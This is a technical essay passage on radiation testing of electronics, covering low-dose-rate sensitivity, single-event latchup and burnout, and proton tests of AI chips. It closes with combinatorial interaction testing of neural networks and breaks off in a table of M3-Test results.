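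Some bipolar transistors degrade more when a given dose arrives slowly rather than quickly. Researchers first identified this effect in 1991 and demonstrated it in whole circuits in 1994, according to *ELDRS in Bipolar Linear Circuits* (Pease, Schrimpf and Fleetwood, 2009). They named it enhanced low-dose-rate sensitivity, or ELDRS. By 2008, published lists contained 30 widely used types of susceptible circuit.

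For these parts the fast test was not conservative. Method 1019 gained a warning about bipolar parts in 1995 and stronger advice in 1997, but it had no dedicated ELDRS test until 2003, nine years after the circuit results. ECSS still warns that a part sold as "rad-hard" can do significantly worse in space if its manufacturer tested it under unrepresentative conditions, and gives ELDRS as the example.

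Time alone does not explain the effect. In an experiment Shaneyfelt describes, engineers exposed one group of LM111 comparators at 0.01 rad/s and another to the same doses at 50 rad/s. They then left the fast group at room temperature for as long as the slow exposure had lasted, so that damage had the same time to develop in both groups. At higher doses the slow group was still much worse, as measured by input current. A fast exposure followed by a wait often predicts the behaviour of MOS chips in orbit quite well, but for many bipolar circuits it does not.

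*Enhanced Low Dose Rate Sensitivity at Ultra-Low Dose Rates*, by Chen, Pease and colleagues, summarizes the leading explanation, which is that more electrons and holes recombine at high dose rates. The oxides concerned are thick and the electric field in them is weak, so holes move through them slowly and spend time in shallow traps. In a fast exposure, new holes form before the earlier ones have left. The accumulated positive charge disturbs the weak field, more holes recombine with electrons, and less charge ends up where it can do harm. In a slow exposure, fewer holes are in the oxide at once, so fewer of them recombine.

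Hydrogen is the other part of the explanation. Moving or trapped holes can release hydrogen ions, which create interface traps, and more of these ions survive recombination at low dose rates. In both cases, a fast exposure destroys some of the charge that would have caused damage, and waiting afterwards cannot restore it. This would account for the LM111 result.

The explanation fits some odd manufacturing evidence. Parts from a single production lot can be sensitive to dose rate only when they have a particular protective top layer, and hydrogen introduced during packaging can also change the result. Shaneyfelt therefore recommends that laboratories test parts in their final packages.

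ELDRS also occurs in space. Turflinger, Schmeichel and colleagues (2004), in *Solar Variability and the Near-Earth Environment*, analysed amplifiers and comparators on a satellite experiment that was still sending data more than five years into a planned two-year mission. They reprint a 1998 paper on the first observations of ELDRS there.

### Eight transistors

Chen, Ladbury and colleagues (2012) tested how far the problem extended to transistors sold singly. They exposed eight types at 50 rad/s and, in most cases, also at 10 mrad/s, with four or five samples for each condition. They then calculated an enhancement factor by dividing the change at the low rate by the change at the high rate.

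For the 2N2222, a general-purpose transistor, the factor reached 3.91 after 100 krad. The manufacturer had qualified this grade to 100 krad at a high dose rate, yet two samples went out of specification after only 40 krad at the low dose rate. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the parts tested at the low rate were in metal cans and those tested at the high rate were in ceramic packages. But all the chips had the same wafer and date codes, and the two packages had given matching results as far as the team could check.

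A transistor with a large enhancement factor can still suffer little damage. The 2N5154 also showed strong enhancement, but its gain changed so little that it stayed within specification at 100 krad. The 2N2907 had a factor of only 1.78 and went out of specification after 50 krad. The 2N3700, another low-power, general-purpose transistor of the same polarity as the 2N2222, showed no enhancement. Chen and colleagues could not explain why such similar devices behaved so differently, and they advised testing each type at the dose rate of its mission.

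### What a slow test costs

The test for ELDRS in version 1019.9 uses 21 samples of a circuit. One is a control, and the others are split into four groups of five, one for each combination of dose rate (50 to 300 rad/s, or 10 mrad/s or less) and voltage setting (normal operation or zero volts). If the typical change in a sensitive parameter at the low rate is more than 1.5 times the change at the high rate, the circuit counts as susceptible. Its later production tests must then use the dose rate of the application, a rate of 10 mrad/s or less, or a shortcut that the manufacturer has validated for that part.

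At 10 mrad/s, the 100 krad that took 17 minutes takes 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months. The method also requires a part tested this way to survive 1.5 times its specified dose, which brings the total to almost six months. With the same margin, a part that had to meet Europa Clipper's goal of 300 krad would need about 17 months. At 1 mrad/s, 100 krad takes more than three years even without the margin.

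The 10 mrad/s rate was a compromise. In most of the parts tested by 2007, the extra damage levelled off around that rate, and Shaneyfelt knew of only one exception, a Motorola amplifier. *Evaluation of proposed hardness assurance method for bipolar linear circuits* (1998) found that a test at 10 mrad/s came within a factor of 2 of the worst response in all cases but one.

Chen, Pease and colleagues later went down to 0.5 mrad/s with more than twenty types of part and found several more exceptions. The worst was the TL750L, a commercial voltage regulator:

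| Dose rate | Dose at first failure | Length of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mrad/s | 60 krad | 69 days |
| 5 mrad/s | 35 krad | 81 days |
| 1 mrad/s | 20 krad | 231 days |
| 0.5 mrad/s | 10 krad | 231 days |

Under the rule of 1.5, a regulator that first fails at 60 krad could be rated for just under 40 krad, about four times the dose that made it fail at 0.5 mrad/s. Closer monitoring would not have helped, because the failures were abrupt, with no earlier drift in the output voltage or any other measured parameter. Most of the other sensitive parts stayed within specification, including a radiation-hardened regulator qualified at 10 mrad/s whose output also shifted more at the slower rates. The standard slow test therefore gives a good bound for many bipolar circuits, but it does not guarantee one for all of them.

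Engineers have looked for a faster substitute for slow exposure. Heating the part during exposure helps the charge to move, but it also repairs damage, and the best temperature varies by technology. In the 1998 evaluation, exposure at 100°C and a moderate dose rate came within a factor of 3 of the worst response for 8 of 11 circuits, and for some it overstated the damage. Method 1019 included a hot test when ELDRS testing was introduced in 2003, but the hot test was removed as a ready-made option three years later. A manufacturer may still use one, but only after comparing it with a slow exposure of the same part type and choosing a margin that covers the difference.

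Such a margin can apply to the damage instead of the dose. *MIL STD 883K* gives the example of an input current that rises from 30 to 70 nanoamperes at the specified dose. With a margin of 2, the engineer doubles the rise from 40 to 80 nanoamperes, adds it to the original 30, and records 110. If the limit is 100, the part fails even though no sample exceeded that limit.

A European project tried another shortcut, described in *ELDRS* (Beck, Wind and Latocha, 2011), a report for the European Space Agency. The team gave five groups of samples doses between 0 and 80 krad at 1 rad/s, which takes less than a day, and then a further 20 krad each at 10 mrad/s. They ran the slow segments in parallel and fitted them together to estimate the whole slow curve up to 100 krad in about 24 days instead of 116. In preliminary results on ten part types, the estimates generally agreed well with a continuous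 slow exposure. However, that reference exposure also ran at 10 mrad/s, so the agreement doesn't show whether the method works for parts like the TL750L, which degrade more at lower dose rates. Chen, Pease and colleagues considered the available shortcuts, including this one, too inconsistent, impractical or little tested to rely on.

Anyone judging test evidence should check whether a low dose rate was applied or calculated. The Texas Instruments report covers a voltage converter made with a combined bipolar and MOS process. The company exposed samples to 50 krad at 157 rad/s, which takes about five minutes, and left them at room temperature for 84 hours. It then divided the dose by the waiting time to get an "effective dose rate" of 165 mrad/s. All samples passed. The calculation is reasonable for MOS damage that recovers with time. But the test would not reveal ELDRS, as the LM111 experiment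 showed, so a buyer would also want evidence that this manufacturing process is free of the effect.

Turflinger and colleagues propose reversing the old arrangement by making exposure at 10 mrad/s the reference, since it resembles conditions on most space missions. The fast test would become an accelerated version that has to be justified for each part type. That seems right in principle, but as they point out, far fewer facilities can run slow tests than fast ones. A guide from ASTM, the American standards body, explicitly describes the choice as a trade-off between a less pessimistic test and less testing effort.

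### The worst voltage

For many chips, the worst-case test uses the highest voltage the part allows, because the thick oxides between neighbouring transistors, called field oxides, leak more after exposure under a stronger electric field. The average field in these oxides is weak, but simulations of a 5-volt chip gave about 6 million volts per centimetre (6 MV/cm) at the corners, where the oxides meet the edge of a transistor. The worst setting for such a chip is the full supply voltage on the gate, with the other terminals grounded.

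Damage to gate oxides, by contrast, peaks in fields between 1 and 2 MV/cm, because too many electrons and holes recombine in weaker fields and passing holes are less likely to be trapped in stronger ones. Across an oxide 10 nanometres thick, that range corresponds to 1 to 2 volts, so 5 volts does less damage than 1 or 2. This matters little for modern chips, because their field oxides cause most of the leakage and the maximum supply voltage is again the worst case. But an engineer who did not know which oxide was failing could still choose the wrong test voltage.

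In silicon-on-insulator chips, the transistors sit in a thin film of silicon over a buried oxide layer. Positive charge in that layer can open a leakage path along the underside of the film. For one common type, called partially depleted, the worst setting puts the supply voltage on both ends of the transistor and grounds the gate. Switching the transistor on, which is the worst case for field oxides, did the least damage of the three settings tested. Shaneyfelt recommends that engineers test individual transistors of this kind in both settings. A memory chip roughly covers both already, since about half its transistors are on and half off whatever data it holds.

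Some bipolar circuits degrade most with no voltage applied. This fits the account of ELDRS above, since without an applied voltage the field is weak and the crowding of charge matters most. A spare unit that sits switched off on a spacecraft may therefore degrade faster than the one in use. The worst condition also depends on what the engineer measures. A circuit's input current generally degrades most when all the pins are grounded, while its offset voltage, the small error between its two inputs, degrades most under a steady applied voltage. Some bipolar parts do not follow the zero-volt pattern. In the 2012 tests, the 2N2222 degraded much more with voltage applied than with its terminals grounded.

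| What fails | Worst voltage during exposure |
|---|---|
| Gate oxide | The one that gives 1 to 2 MV/cm |
| Field oxide | Maximum supply on the gate, other terminals grounded |
| Buried oxide (partially depleted type) | Supply on both ends of the transistor, gate grounded |
| Input current of many ELDRS circuits | None, with all pins grounded |
| Offset voltage of the same circuits | A steady applied voltage |

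The setting that causes the most damage often differs from the one that reveals it. A transistor develops the most leakage when it is exposed while switched on, but the engineer can see the leakage only after switching it off. For memories, engineers write a checkerboard of ones and zeros before the exposure and measure the current with the opposite checkerboard, because keeping the same pattern would hide part of the damage.

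### Irradiate cool, measure hot

Temperature creates a similar problem. Heat reduces trapped charge, so both the American and the European methods keep parts near room temperature during exposure and measurement. But a chip in service may have to work at 80°C or more, and heat increases leakage even in an undamaged chip.

Shaneyfelt reports tests of a commercial one-megabit memory from Cypress Semiconductor. Engineers exposed the chips to protons at 25°C and measured them at both 25°C and 80°C after each step. At 72 krad, the chips leaked 2.5 milliamperes at 25°C and 5.1 milliamperes at 80°C. They still worked when measured at 25°C after 161 krad, the highest dose in the experiment, but failed at doses above 72 krad when measured at 80°C. A laboratory that followed the standard method would have recorded at least 161 krad for a chip that could not be relied on much past 72 krad when hot.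 The two doses differ by a factor of about 2.2, enough to use up a design margin like Europa Clipper's.

Running the whole test hot would not fix this, since the heat would repair some of the damage before anyone measured it. Shaneyfelt's remedy is to keep the part at room temperature until it has received its full dose, then measure it at the lowest temperature it will face, at room temperature, and at the highest temperature it will face. The same three measurements follow the week in the oven. Other parts may do worse in the cold, so both ends of the range matter. The experiment did not cover parts that are already hot or cold during irradiation, so it remains unclear whether the remedy works for them.

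### Choosing combinations

Testing every combination is impractical. Five dose rates, three voltage settings, three exposure temperatures and three measurement temperatures make 135 combinations. At five samples each, a laboratory would need 675 parts, many of them for months. Testing only the extremes needs fewer parts but is unsafe. Testing only at the highest dose rate would have missed ELDRS, using only the highest voltage would have led to less damage in the buried oxide, and using only the highest temperature would have repaired part of the damage in the memory chips.

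Knowing the failure mechanism narrows the choice of test conditions. An engineer who knows that field-oxide leakage limits a memory chip can irradiate it cool at full voltage, then measure it hot with the opposite data pattern. For a bipolar amplifier, similar reasoning leads to the four groups in the ELDRS test. Shaneyfelt accepts that any general method must be too harsh for some parts to cover the worst case for the rest.

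Laboratories had been using Method 1019 for 13 years when researchers identified ELDRS, and nobody could have worked out from the earlier fast tests that the same dose would do more damage when delivered slowly. Even now, an engineer who understands the general mechanism may be unable to predict which of two similar parts has the problem, as the 2N2222 and the 2N3700 show. Engineers have therefore checked each part type at a few well-chosen combinations of conditions, including at least one close to real use. Choosing those combinations is much harder for an AI component, because its developers seldom have a comparable account of why it fails on one input and not on another.

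## Testing for failures caused by single particles

A gamma source affects every transistor in a chip at once, so a few samples are enough to show how a part responds to accumulated dose. But a single-event effect depends on where one particle lands, and the sensitive spots are tiny. An engineer might wait years for a particle to hit one in orbit, while an accelerator can send millions of particles per square centimetre through the chip in a few minutes.

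### From a beam to a curve

To test a memory chip, an engineer writes a known pattern, sends a measured fluence of ions through the chip, reads the memory back and counts the flipped bits to get the cross-section for that ion. The engineer then repeats the run with other ions. Heavier ions generally deposit more energy per unit of path, so a series from neon to xenon covers a wide range of LET. Tilting the chip gives effective LET values between those of the ions, because an ion that crosses a thin sensitive layer at an angle *θ* travels 1/cos *θ* times as far through it. At 60° the ion deposits twice the charge, so engineers plot it as if it had twice the LET.

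The cross-section, plotted against LET, typically stays at zero up to a threshold, climbs steeply, and levels off once nearly every ion that hits a sensitive spot causes an upset. The threshold indicates how much charge the part can tolerate, and the height of the plateau indicates the total area of its sensitive spots.

A run without upsets gives only an upper limit on the cross-section. If a fluence produces three upsets on average, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5%. An engineer who sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the cross-section is below 3 divided by the fluence. After 10⁷ ions per square centimetre, that limit is 3 × 10⁻⁷ cm².

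For protons, engineers plot the cross-section against energy instead of LET. A proton's LET is too low to upset most parts directly, but occasionally a proton hits an atomic nucleus in the chip and produces fragments with much higher LET, which can fly off in any direction.

The March 2025 revision of the European standard ECSS-Q-ST-60-15C uses the LET threshold to decide which particles a project must analyse:

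| LET threshold (MeV·cm²/mg) | Environment to analyse |
|---|---|
| Below 15 | Heavy ions and protons |
| 15 to 60 | Heavy ions only |
| Above 60 | None |

According to ECSS, engineers commonly regard parts with a threshold above 60 as immune in space. The limits apply to silicon, and a project has to recalculate them for materials such as silicon carbide or gallium nitride. ECSS also warns that a proton may directly cause an upset in chips with features of 65 nanometres or less and a threshold below 1. It accepts test data only if the test conditions, including voltage, temperature, clock frequency and test pattern, were "worse or equivalent to the application".

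The limit of 15 probably comes from the physics of silicon. According to Shaneyfelt, a proton that hits a silicon nucleus produces fragments with an LET of at most about 11. But chips also contain copper, titanium and tungsten, and calculations show that 500 MeV protons hitting these metals can produce fragments with an LET of up to about 34. Under the table's rules, a silicon part with a threshold of 20 needs no proton analysis, although fragments from a proton hitting tungsten could in principle exceed that threshold. Such collisions are rare, so the omission matters mainly for failures that a mission cannot tolerate even once.

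### Protons that were too slow

One such failure is latchup. Neighbouring transistors in many chips form an unintended switch between the power supply and ground. A particle can turn this switch on, and it stays on until the chip loses power. The current through it can destroy the chip.

The worst conditions for latchup are the highest supply voltage and the highest temperature. In one memory with a nominal supply of 3.3 volts, raising the voltage from 1.5 to 3.6 volts increased the latchup cross-section about a thousandfold. Other memories latched up three to four times as readily at 85°C as at 25°C. Keeping the part cool, as a laboratory would in a total-dose test, would therefore understate the risk.

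A test can miss latchup if the protons' energy is too low. Shaneyfelt reports tests of memories from five manufacturers, all at 85°C. One memory did not latch up until the protons reached 225 MeV, and another not until 495 MeV, but many of the facilities that engineers had used for such tests offered only 60 to 200 MeV. A laboratory with a 200 MeV beam would have passed both memories. Protons in Earth's radiation belts can reach 400 MeV, enough to cause latchup in the first memory, and cosmic-ray protons can reach 1,000 MeV, enough to cause it in both.

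The angle of the beam also affects the cross-section. In another experiment, engineers exposed memories at 75°C to protons arriving head-on and at 85°, almost parallel to the chip's surface. The cross-section was larger at the grazing angle for every energy they tried. Shaneyfelt attributes this to the energies and ranges of the fragments and to the chip's greater sensitivity to fragments that cross it at a slant. He recommends testing at both angles because protons that enter from the side may lose energy in the package and the circuit board.

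These latchups have small cross-sections, so a spacecraft with one such memory may never experience one, though a system with thousands of these memories is more likely to. Ruling out latchup would take a higher fluence than one sample can receive before the accumulated dose damages it, so a laboratory would have to spread the exposure over many samples. Shaneyfelt suggests using heavy ions if no nearby accelerator can match the mission's highest proton energy. A part that does not latch up with ions above an LET of about 40 should not do so with protons, unless chipmakers introduce materials that produce even more damaging fragments.

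### The same LET at a different energy

Heavy ions raise a similar problem. Most test facilities supply ions with 1 to 10 MeV per nucleon (a proton or neutron in the nucleus), while ions in space most often have a few hundred. Engineers had generally assumed that this difference did not matter as long as the LET was the same.

Sandia's 128-kilobit radiation-hardened memory is a counterexample. With low-energy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory, its upset threshold was an LET of about 28. Repeated exposures there at an LET of 24, totalling more than 2 × 10⁸ ions per square centimetre, caused no upsets. With ions of 15 to 40 MeV per nucleon at Texas A&M University, the same type of memory upset at an LET of 12, with a cross-section of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ cm². By the rule of 3 divided by the fluence, the cross-section at Brookhaven was at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ cm² at an LET of 24, which is smaller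 than the cross-section measured with the faster ions at half that LET.

The likely explanation is that fast ions sometimes hit a nucleus, as protons do, and produce fragments with a higher LET than the ion itself. Shaneyfelt could not rule out a difference in the shape of the charge trail as the cause, and he wanted further tests to rule out contamination of the beam. If fragments are responsible, the horizontal axis of the usual graph is wrong for these events, because it shows the LET of the incoming ion instead of the fragment that caused the upset. The cosine correction also fails, because fragments do not follow the ion's path.

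The effect is easy to miss. With a cross-section of 4 × 10⁻⁸ cm², a run of 10⁷ ions per square centimetre produces 0.4 upsets on average, and two runs in three would show none. Shaneyfelt recommends at least 5 × 10⁷, which would produce two on average. In ordinary commercial memories, direct upsets are so common that they hide the rare ones caused by fragments. The problem therefore mainly concerns hardened parts, which engineers choose for the systems that can least tolerate an upset.

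### When one kind of damage changes another

Qualification plans usually test accumulated dose and single-event effects separately, on separate samples. A spacecraft's memory is exposed to both, and the dose can make upsets more likely. In a four-megabit memory, the upset cross-section for 35.4 MeV protons rose sixfold, from 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² after 1.1 krad to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ cm² after 35.5 krad. A test on fresh samples would have given the error rate for the start of the mission, when it was lowest.

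Shaneyfelt links the increase to leakage, which may disturb the voltages that store each bit. Every memory that showed the effect also drew more current after irradiation, so a rise in supply current can indicate that a part needs the combined test.

The data stored in a memory also affect test results. Engineers irradiated another commercial four-megabit memory with a checkerboard pattern stored in it, then measured upsets with either the same pattern or its opposite. At the highest dose, the choice of pattern changed the cross-section by a factor of more than a hundred. The stored pattern is roughly a memory chip's equivalent of an input, and engineers could not have identified the worse pattern by testing only one.

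The order of the tests matters for parts with this sensitivity. The engineer should first give the part its full mission dose under the worst voltages, then take it to the beam quickly, before the leakage fades. Method 1019's week in the oven would spoil the measurement because it removes much of the charge that causes the leakage.

### A mechanism for burnout

Burnout is another destructive single-event effect, and it occurs in power devices, which block high voltages. A single ion can leave damage visible under a microscope. Engineers have long dealt with burnout by testing to find a safe voltage and staying below it. For certain older transistors from International Rectifier, for instance, ECSS allows designers to prevent burnout by using less than half the rated breakdown voltage and restricting the gate voltage. The rule covers only two product generations with ratings below 200 volts,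 so it can't be applied to other designs.

In November 2026 Cristyan Quiñones of North Carolina State University and colleagues published a physical model in *Single-event burnout of AlN diodes under heavy-ion irradiation*. They had set out to measure how much voltage their diodes of aluminium nitride (AlN) could take. Semiconductor Today's *NCSU-led team explains single-event burnout of electronic devices from radiation* describes the mechanism they arrived at:

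1. A heavy ion crosses the diode and frees positive and negative charges along its path.
2. The applied voltage pulls the two kinds of charge apart.
3. The separated charges create a strong electric field in a small region.
4. Above a critical strength, this field accelerates electrons so much that they free further electrons, which free more in turn.
5. This avalanche releases a great deal of energy in a very small volume, and the diode burns out.

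The university's announcement, NC State News' *Researchers Solved a Physics Puzzle About Radiation* (2026), presents this as the answer to a longstanding question, though engineers already understood some of the mechanism. *Stochastic first-passage modeling of single-event burnout in SiC power MOSFETs* (2026), a statistical treatment of the same failure in silicon carbide transistors, cites work on the mechanism dating back to 1992, and earlier simulations had pointed to avalanches and local heating. The NC State work adds an analytical model that, according to the team, fits both their own burnout data and data from other devices and materials.

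An engineer who understands how a device fails knows which quantity to measure, which here is the electric field rather than the voltage. If 600 volts fall evenly across a layer 3 micrometres thick, the field is 2 MV/cm, and across 6 micrometres it is 1 MV/cm. A table of safe voltages would therefore make the thicker device look as if it were made of a better material. According to GeekRadar's *How much electric field can a diode withstand* (2026), the aluminium nitride diodes withstood close to ten times the field that other common semiconductors did, and the burnout field fell as the linear energy transfer (LET) of the ions rose. An engineer who knows that burnout depends on field and LET can estimate how a change in thickness will affect a device before anyone builds it, and can choose which voltages and ions to test first.

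Beam tests are still necessary even with the model. Someone has to measure the critical field of a new material, and GeekRadar describes the model as successful for simple vertical devices, whereas many power transistors have more complicated internal fields. Fitting existing data is also easier than predicting new data. A more demanding check would be to calculate the burnout voltage of an untested design before testing it in the beam.

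Without a known mechanism to explain it, a limit that held when an AI component was tested on one set of images may not hold for the next set, just as a voltage that is safe for one generation of transistors may not be safe for the next.

### AI chips in the beam

Engineers have begun to test the chips that run AI in the same way. Google wants to operate data centres in orbit, and *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports a proton test of the company's Trillium Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip designed for machine learning. The chip ran at full power in a 67 MeV beam. Some test programs exercised its memory, others its arithmetic circuits, and one ran a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

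Accumulated dose was not a serious problem. The team expected a dose of about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad in five years, in the planned orbit behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium. The memory stacked beside the processor began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose they gave a single chip.

Single particles had more effect. About once every 14 to 20 rad, depending on the program, the chip produced a wrong result without reporting any error, which engineers call silent data corruption. A rad from this beam corresponds to 7.9 × 10⁶ protons per square centimetre, so at 20 rad per event the cross-section is

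1 ÷ (20 × 7.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁹ cm² per chip

The memory produced an uncorrectable error about once every 44 rad, but it flagged those errors. For a chip that answers one query a second, the team estimates about one silent failure per 3 million queries in orbit. They consider this rate probably acceptable for running a model but leave open how it would affect training, where a wrong number can carry over into later steps.

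The test cannot rule out latchup from faster protons or from the heavy ions in cosmic rays, which the team did not use. The beam's protons had far less energy than the 225 and 495 MeV at which two of the memory chips Shaneyfelt tested first latched up, and they lost some energy in a heat sink and the circuit board before they reached the chip.

Chips can also be tested in space. Google launched a prototype satellite carrying four TPUs on 1 October 2026, partly to find out how they cope with radiation (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). The satellite returned its first AI response later that month (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). If the chips run continuously and receive the expected 150 rad a year, together they should produce around 35 silent corruptions a year, enough for a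 rough check of the beam result. Testing only four chips would reveal little about rare destructive events.

A smaller experiment shows how silent corruption can escape notice. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) irradiated a circuit board with protons while it ran an image classifier under Linux. The classifier processed blocks of 100 images, drawn at random from a fixed set of ten. In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although the set contained no birds. Answers still arrived every 23 to 24 milliseconds, the system log recorded no related error, and the power readings were normal. The memory test before the block had also found nothing. The fault was visible only when the answers were compared with the correct ones.

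Repeating the calculation would not have helped, since the corrupted state persisted through 39 calculations in a row. It was still there when the scheduled reload of the accelerator ended the observation. The next block failed to complete, so nobody knows whether the reload would have cleared it. Memon and colleagues count the episode as one event because one disturbance probably caused all 39 errors.

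They recorded two episodes of wrong output and seven service interruptions. All nine began under a wide beam that also covered the board's memory, and none under a narrower beam aimed at the processor. That suggests a role for the memory, but the wide-beam runs came later, when the board had absorbed more dose. For wrong outputs alone, there were too few events to show a difference between the beams. The wide beam gave a cross-section of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², which is below the upper limit of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² for the narrow beam, where no events occurred.

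Beam tests of this kind show that an output went wrong but rarely how. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (2025) notes that engineers can observe few signals inside a chip during irradiation, so it flips bits in a simulated accelerator chip instead to trace how the errors spread. Simulation, however, includes only the faults that someone thought to simulate. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a survey, notes that errors can also enter through drivers, the operating system or stored data, so a reliable chip is not enough for a reliable service.

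### Why a pass does not cover unusual inputs

For an input *x*, *f*(*x*) is the undisturbed chip's output, *g*(*x*) is its output in the beam, and *y*(*x*) is the right answer. A beam test checks for cases where *g*(*x*) differs from *f*(*x*). Someone certifying an AI component also needs to know how often *f*(*x*) differs from *y*(*x*), which a beam test doesn't measure.

The choice of test images can make the distinction easy to overlook. Before the exposure, Memon and colleagues confirmed that the network classified all ten of their images correctly. For those images *f* and *y* were the same, so any wrong answer pointed to a disturbance of the hardware or software. This is a good way to measure the effect of radiation, but it excludes every image that the network would have got wrong anyway.

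*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a test that showed both kinds of error. The experimenters used a neutron beam to irradiate hardware running a network that reads handwritten digits. The network's accuracy stayed near 82% in runs of about 20 minutes but dropped abruptly in two of six runs of about four hours. The drops would interest a radiation engineer, but even in the stable runs the network misread about 18% of the digits, and perfect shielding would not have prevented those errors. Likewise, a TPU that computed the invented court cases in the Avianca brief without a hardware error would have passed Google's test.

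In a beam test, a flipped bit changes the network's answer only if it shifts the scores enough to put a different class on top. This should happen more easily with images that the network classifies by a narrow margin than with clear ones, so a test on ten clear images may underestimate the rate of wrong answers in service. This is an inference, but it resembles the result for the memory whose cross-section changed a hundredfold with the stored pattern. A laboratory could check it by including images with narrow margins and recording all of the network's scores, whereas Memon and colleagues recorded only the winning class.

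## Searching for the inputs on which an AI component fails worst

A radiation engineer looks for a chip's worst case by varying a handful of quantities, such as dose rate, voltage, temperature and the stored data pattern. Knowledge of trapped charge or latchup narrows the search to a few dangerous combinations. An engineer looking for the worst inputs to a runway detector or a chatbot can try the same approach, starting with testing conditions in combination, because that part requires the least knowledge of how failures happen.

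### Every pair in 14 tests

Suppose the engineer describes a runway image by ten factors, such as blur, noise, glare and camera tilt, and allows three values for each. Blur is continuous, so the engineer first has to divide it into steps, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out. The ten factors have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. But if every failure needs only one or two particular values, such as strong blur with strong glare, the engineer can find them all with any set of tests that includes every pair of values from two different factors at least once.

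Mathematicians call such a set a pairwise covering array. Each row is a test and each column a factor, and any two columns contain every possible pair of values. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, prints one for four factors with three values each. With image conditions as the factors, and 0, 1 and 2 standing for none, moderate and strong, it looks like this:

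| Test | Blur | Noise | Glare | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Nine tests replace 81 because each one checks six pairs at once. With ten three-valued factors, each test checks 45 of the 405 pairs, so nine tests would again be enough if no pair were repeated. But some repetition is unavoidable, and the smallest possible array has 14 tests, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019). The saving grows with the size of the problem. Bryce, Lei and colleagues give the example of 20 factors with five values each, where 45 tests out of some 95 trillion possible combinations cover every pair.

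Any three factors with three values each have 27 combinations, and the 14 tests can include at most 14 of them, so at least 13 go untested. Stronger arrays cover every combination of three, four or more factors, but the number of tests rises steeply. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) estimate in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that covering every combination of four among 20 factors with ten values each would take about 20,000 tests.

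The method therefore depends on how many factors a typical failure involves. Kuhn and his co-authors, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and NASA, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier collections. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of the faults, and the most complicated fault involved four factors. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of the failures involved only one or two factors, and none involved more than six. Across all the software they reviewed, failures involved at most four to six factors.

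NIST now calls this pattern the interaction rule. If it holds for a system, testing all combinations of up to six factors comes close to testing everything, though NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says this does not guarantee finding every defect. Later work still relies on the rule. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed over 90% of software failures. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) repeats that failures generally involve fewer than six parameters.

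Only 109 of the 342 recalls in the medical database had enough detail to count the conditions. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their conclusion to software whose inputs take a small set of discrete values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events.

### Does the rule hold for learned components?

In ordinary software the rule probably holds because programmers write decisions that use only a few variables. NIST's example is a fault that appears when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. A neural network has few such decisions and combines all its inputs, so there is no obvious reason for its failures to depend on only a few factors. NIST describes testing autonomous systems that contain neural networks as an unsolved problem. The closest thing to AI in the 2004 evidence was the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, which was an expert system rather than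 a learned one. Even there, testing all pairs found over 80% of the bugs in two categories but only about half in two others.

In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) tested whether the rule holds for networks that steer a car from camera images. The factors were changes to the image, such as brightness, contrast and rotation. They discarded any change that moved the steering angle too far on its own, then combined the rest in a pairwise array. This gave 121 tests for one road image. One network steered inconsistently in 29 of them and another in 95.

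Since every change had passed alone, these failures came from combinations. But a test image could contain several changes, so we cannot tell from the counts whether a failure took two changes or five. The second network also based each steering angle on the last 100 video frames, which comes close to the dependence on sequences that the 2004 paper excluded.

A more direct measurement requires testing every combination and then checking what a smaller set would have missed. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) did this with four models that answer questions about photographs. It used five ways to degrade the photograph, such as blur and JPEG compression, and five ways to garble the question, such as typing errors and stray capitals, each at four strengths. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions.

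Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and under all 40 single changes. It got 155 of these (29%) wrong under at least one combination of changes. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the figure was 170 of 658 (26%). In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when the photograph was slightly blurred and again when the question was slightly garbled, but answered "Brown" when both were changed. Wan and Wang reran the failures and about 90% recurred, so chance explains few of them. Grading errors may explain somewhat more, since a manual review confirmed 57 of 71 sampled failures. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

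With all the answers on record, Wan and Wang could compare ways of choosing just 25 combined tests per question. They counted how many of the vulnerable questions each choice would have exposed:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Where other models had failed most | 80% | 80% |

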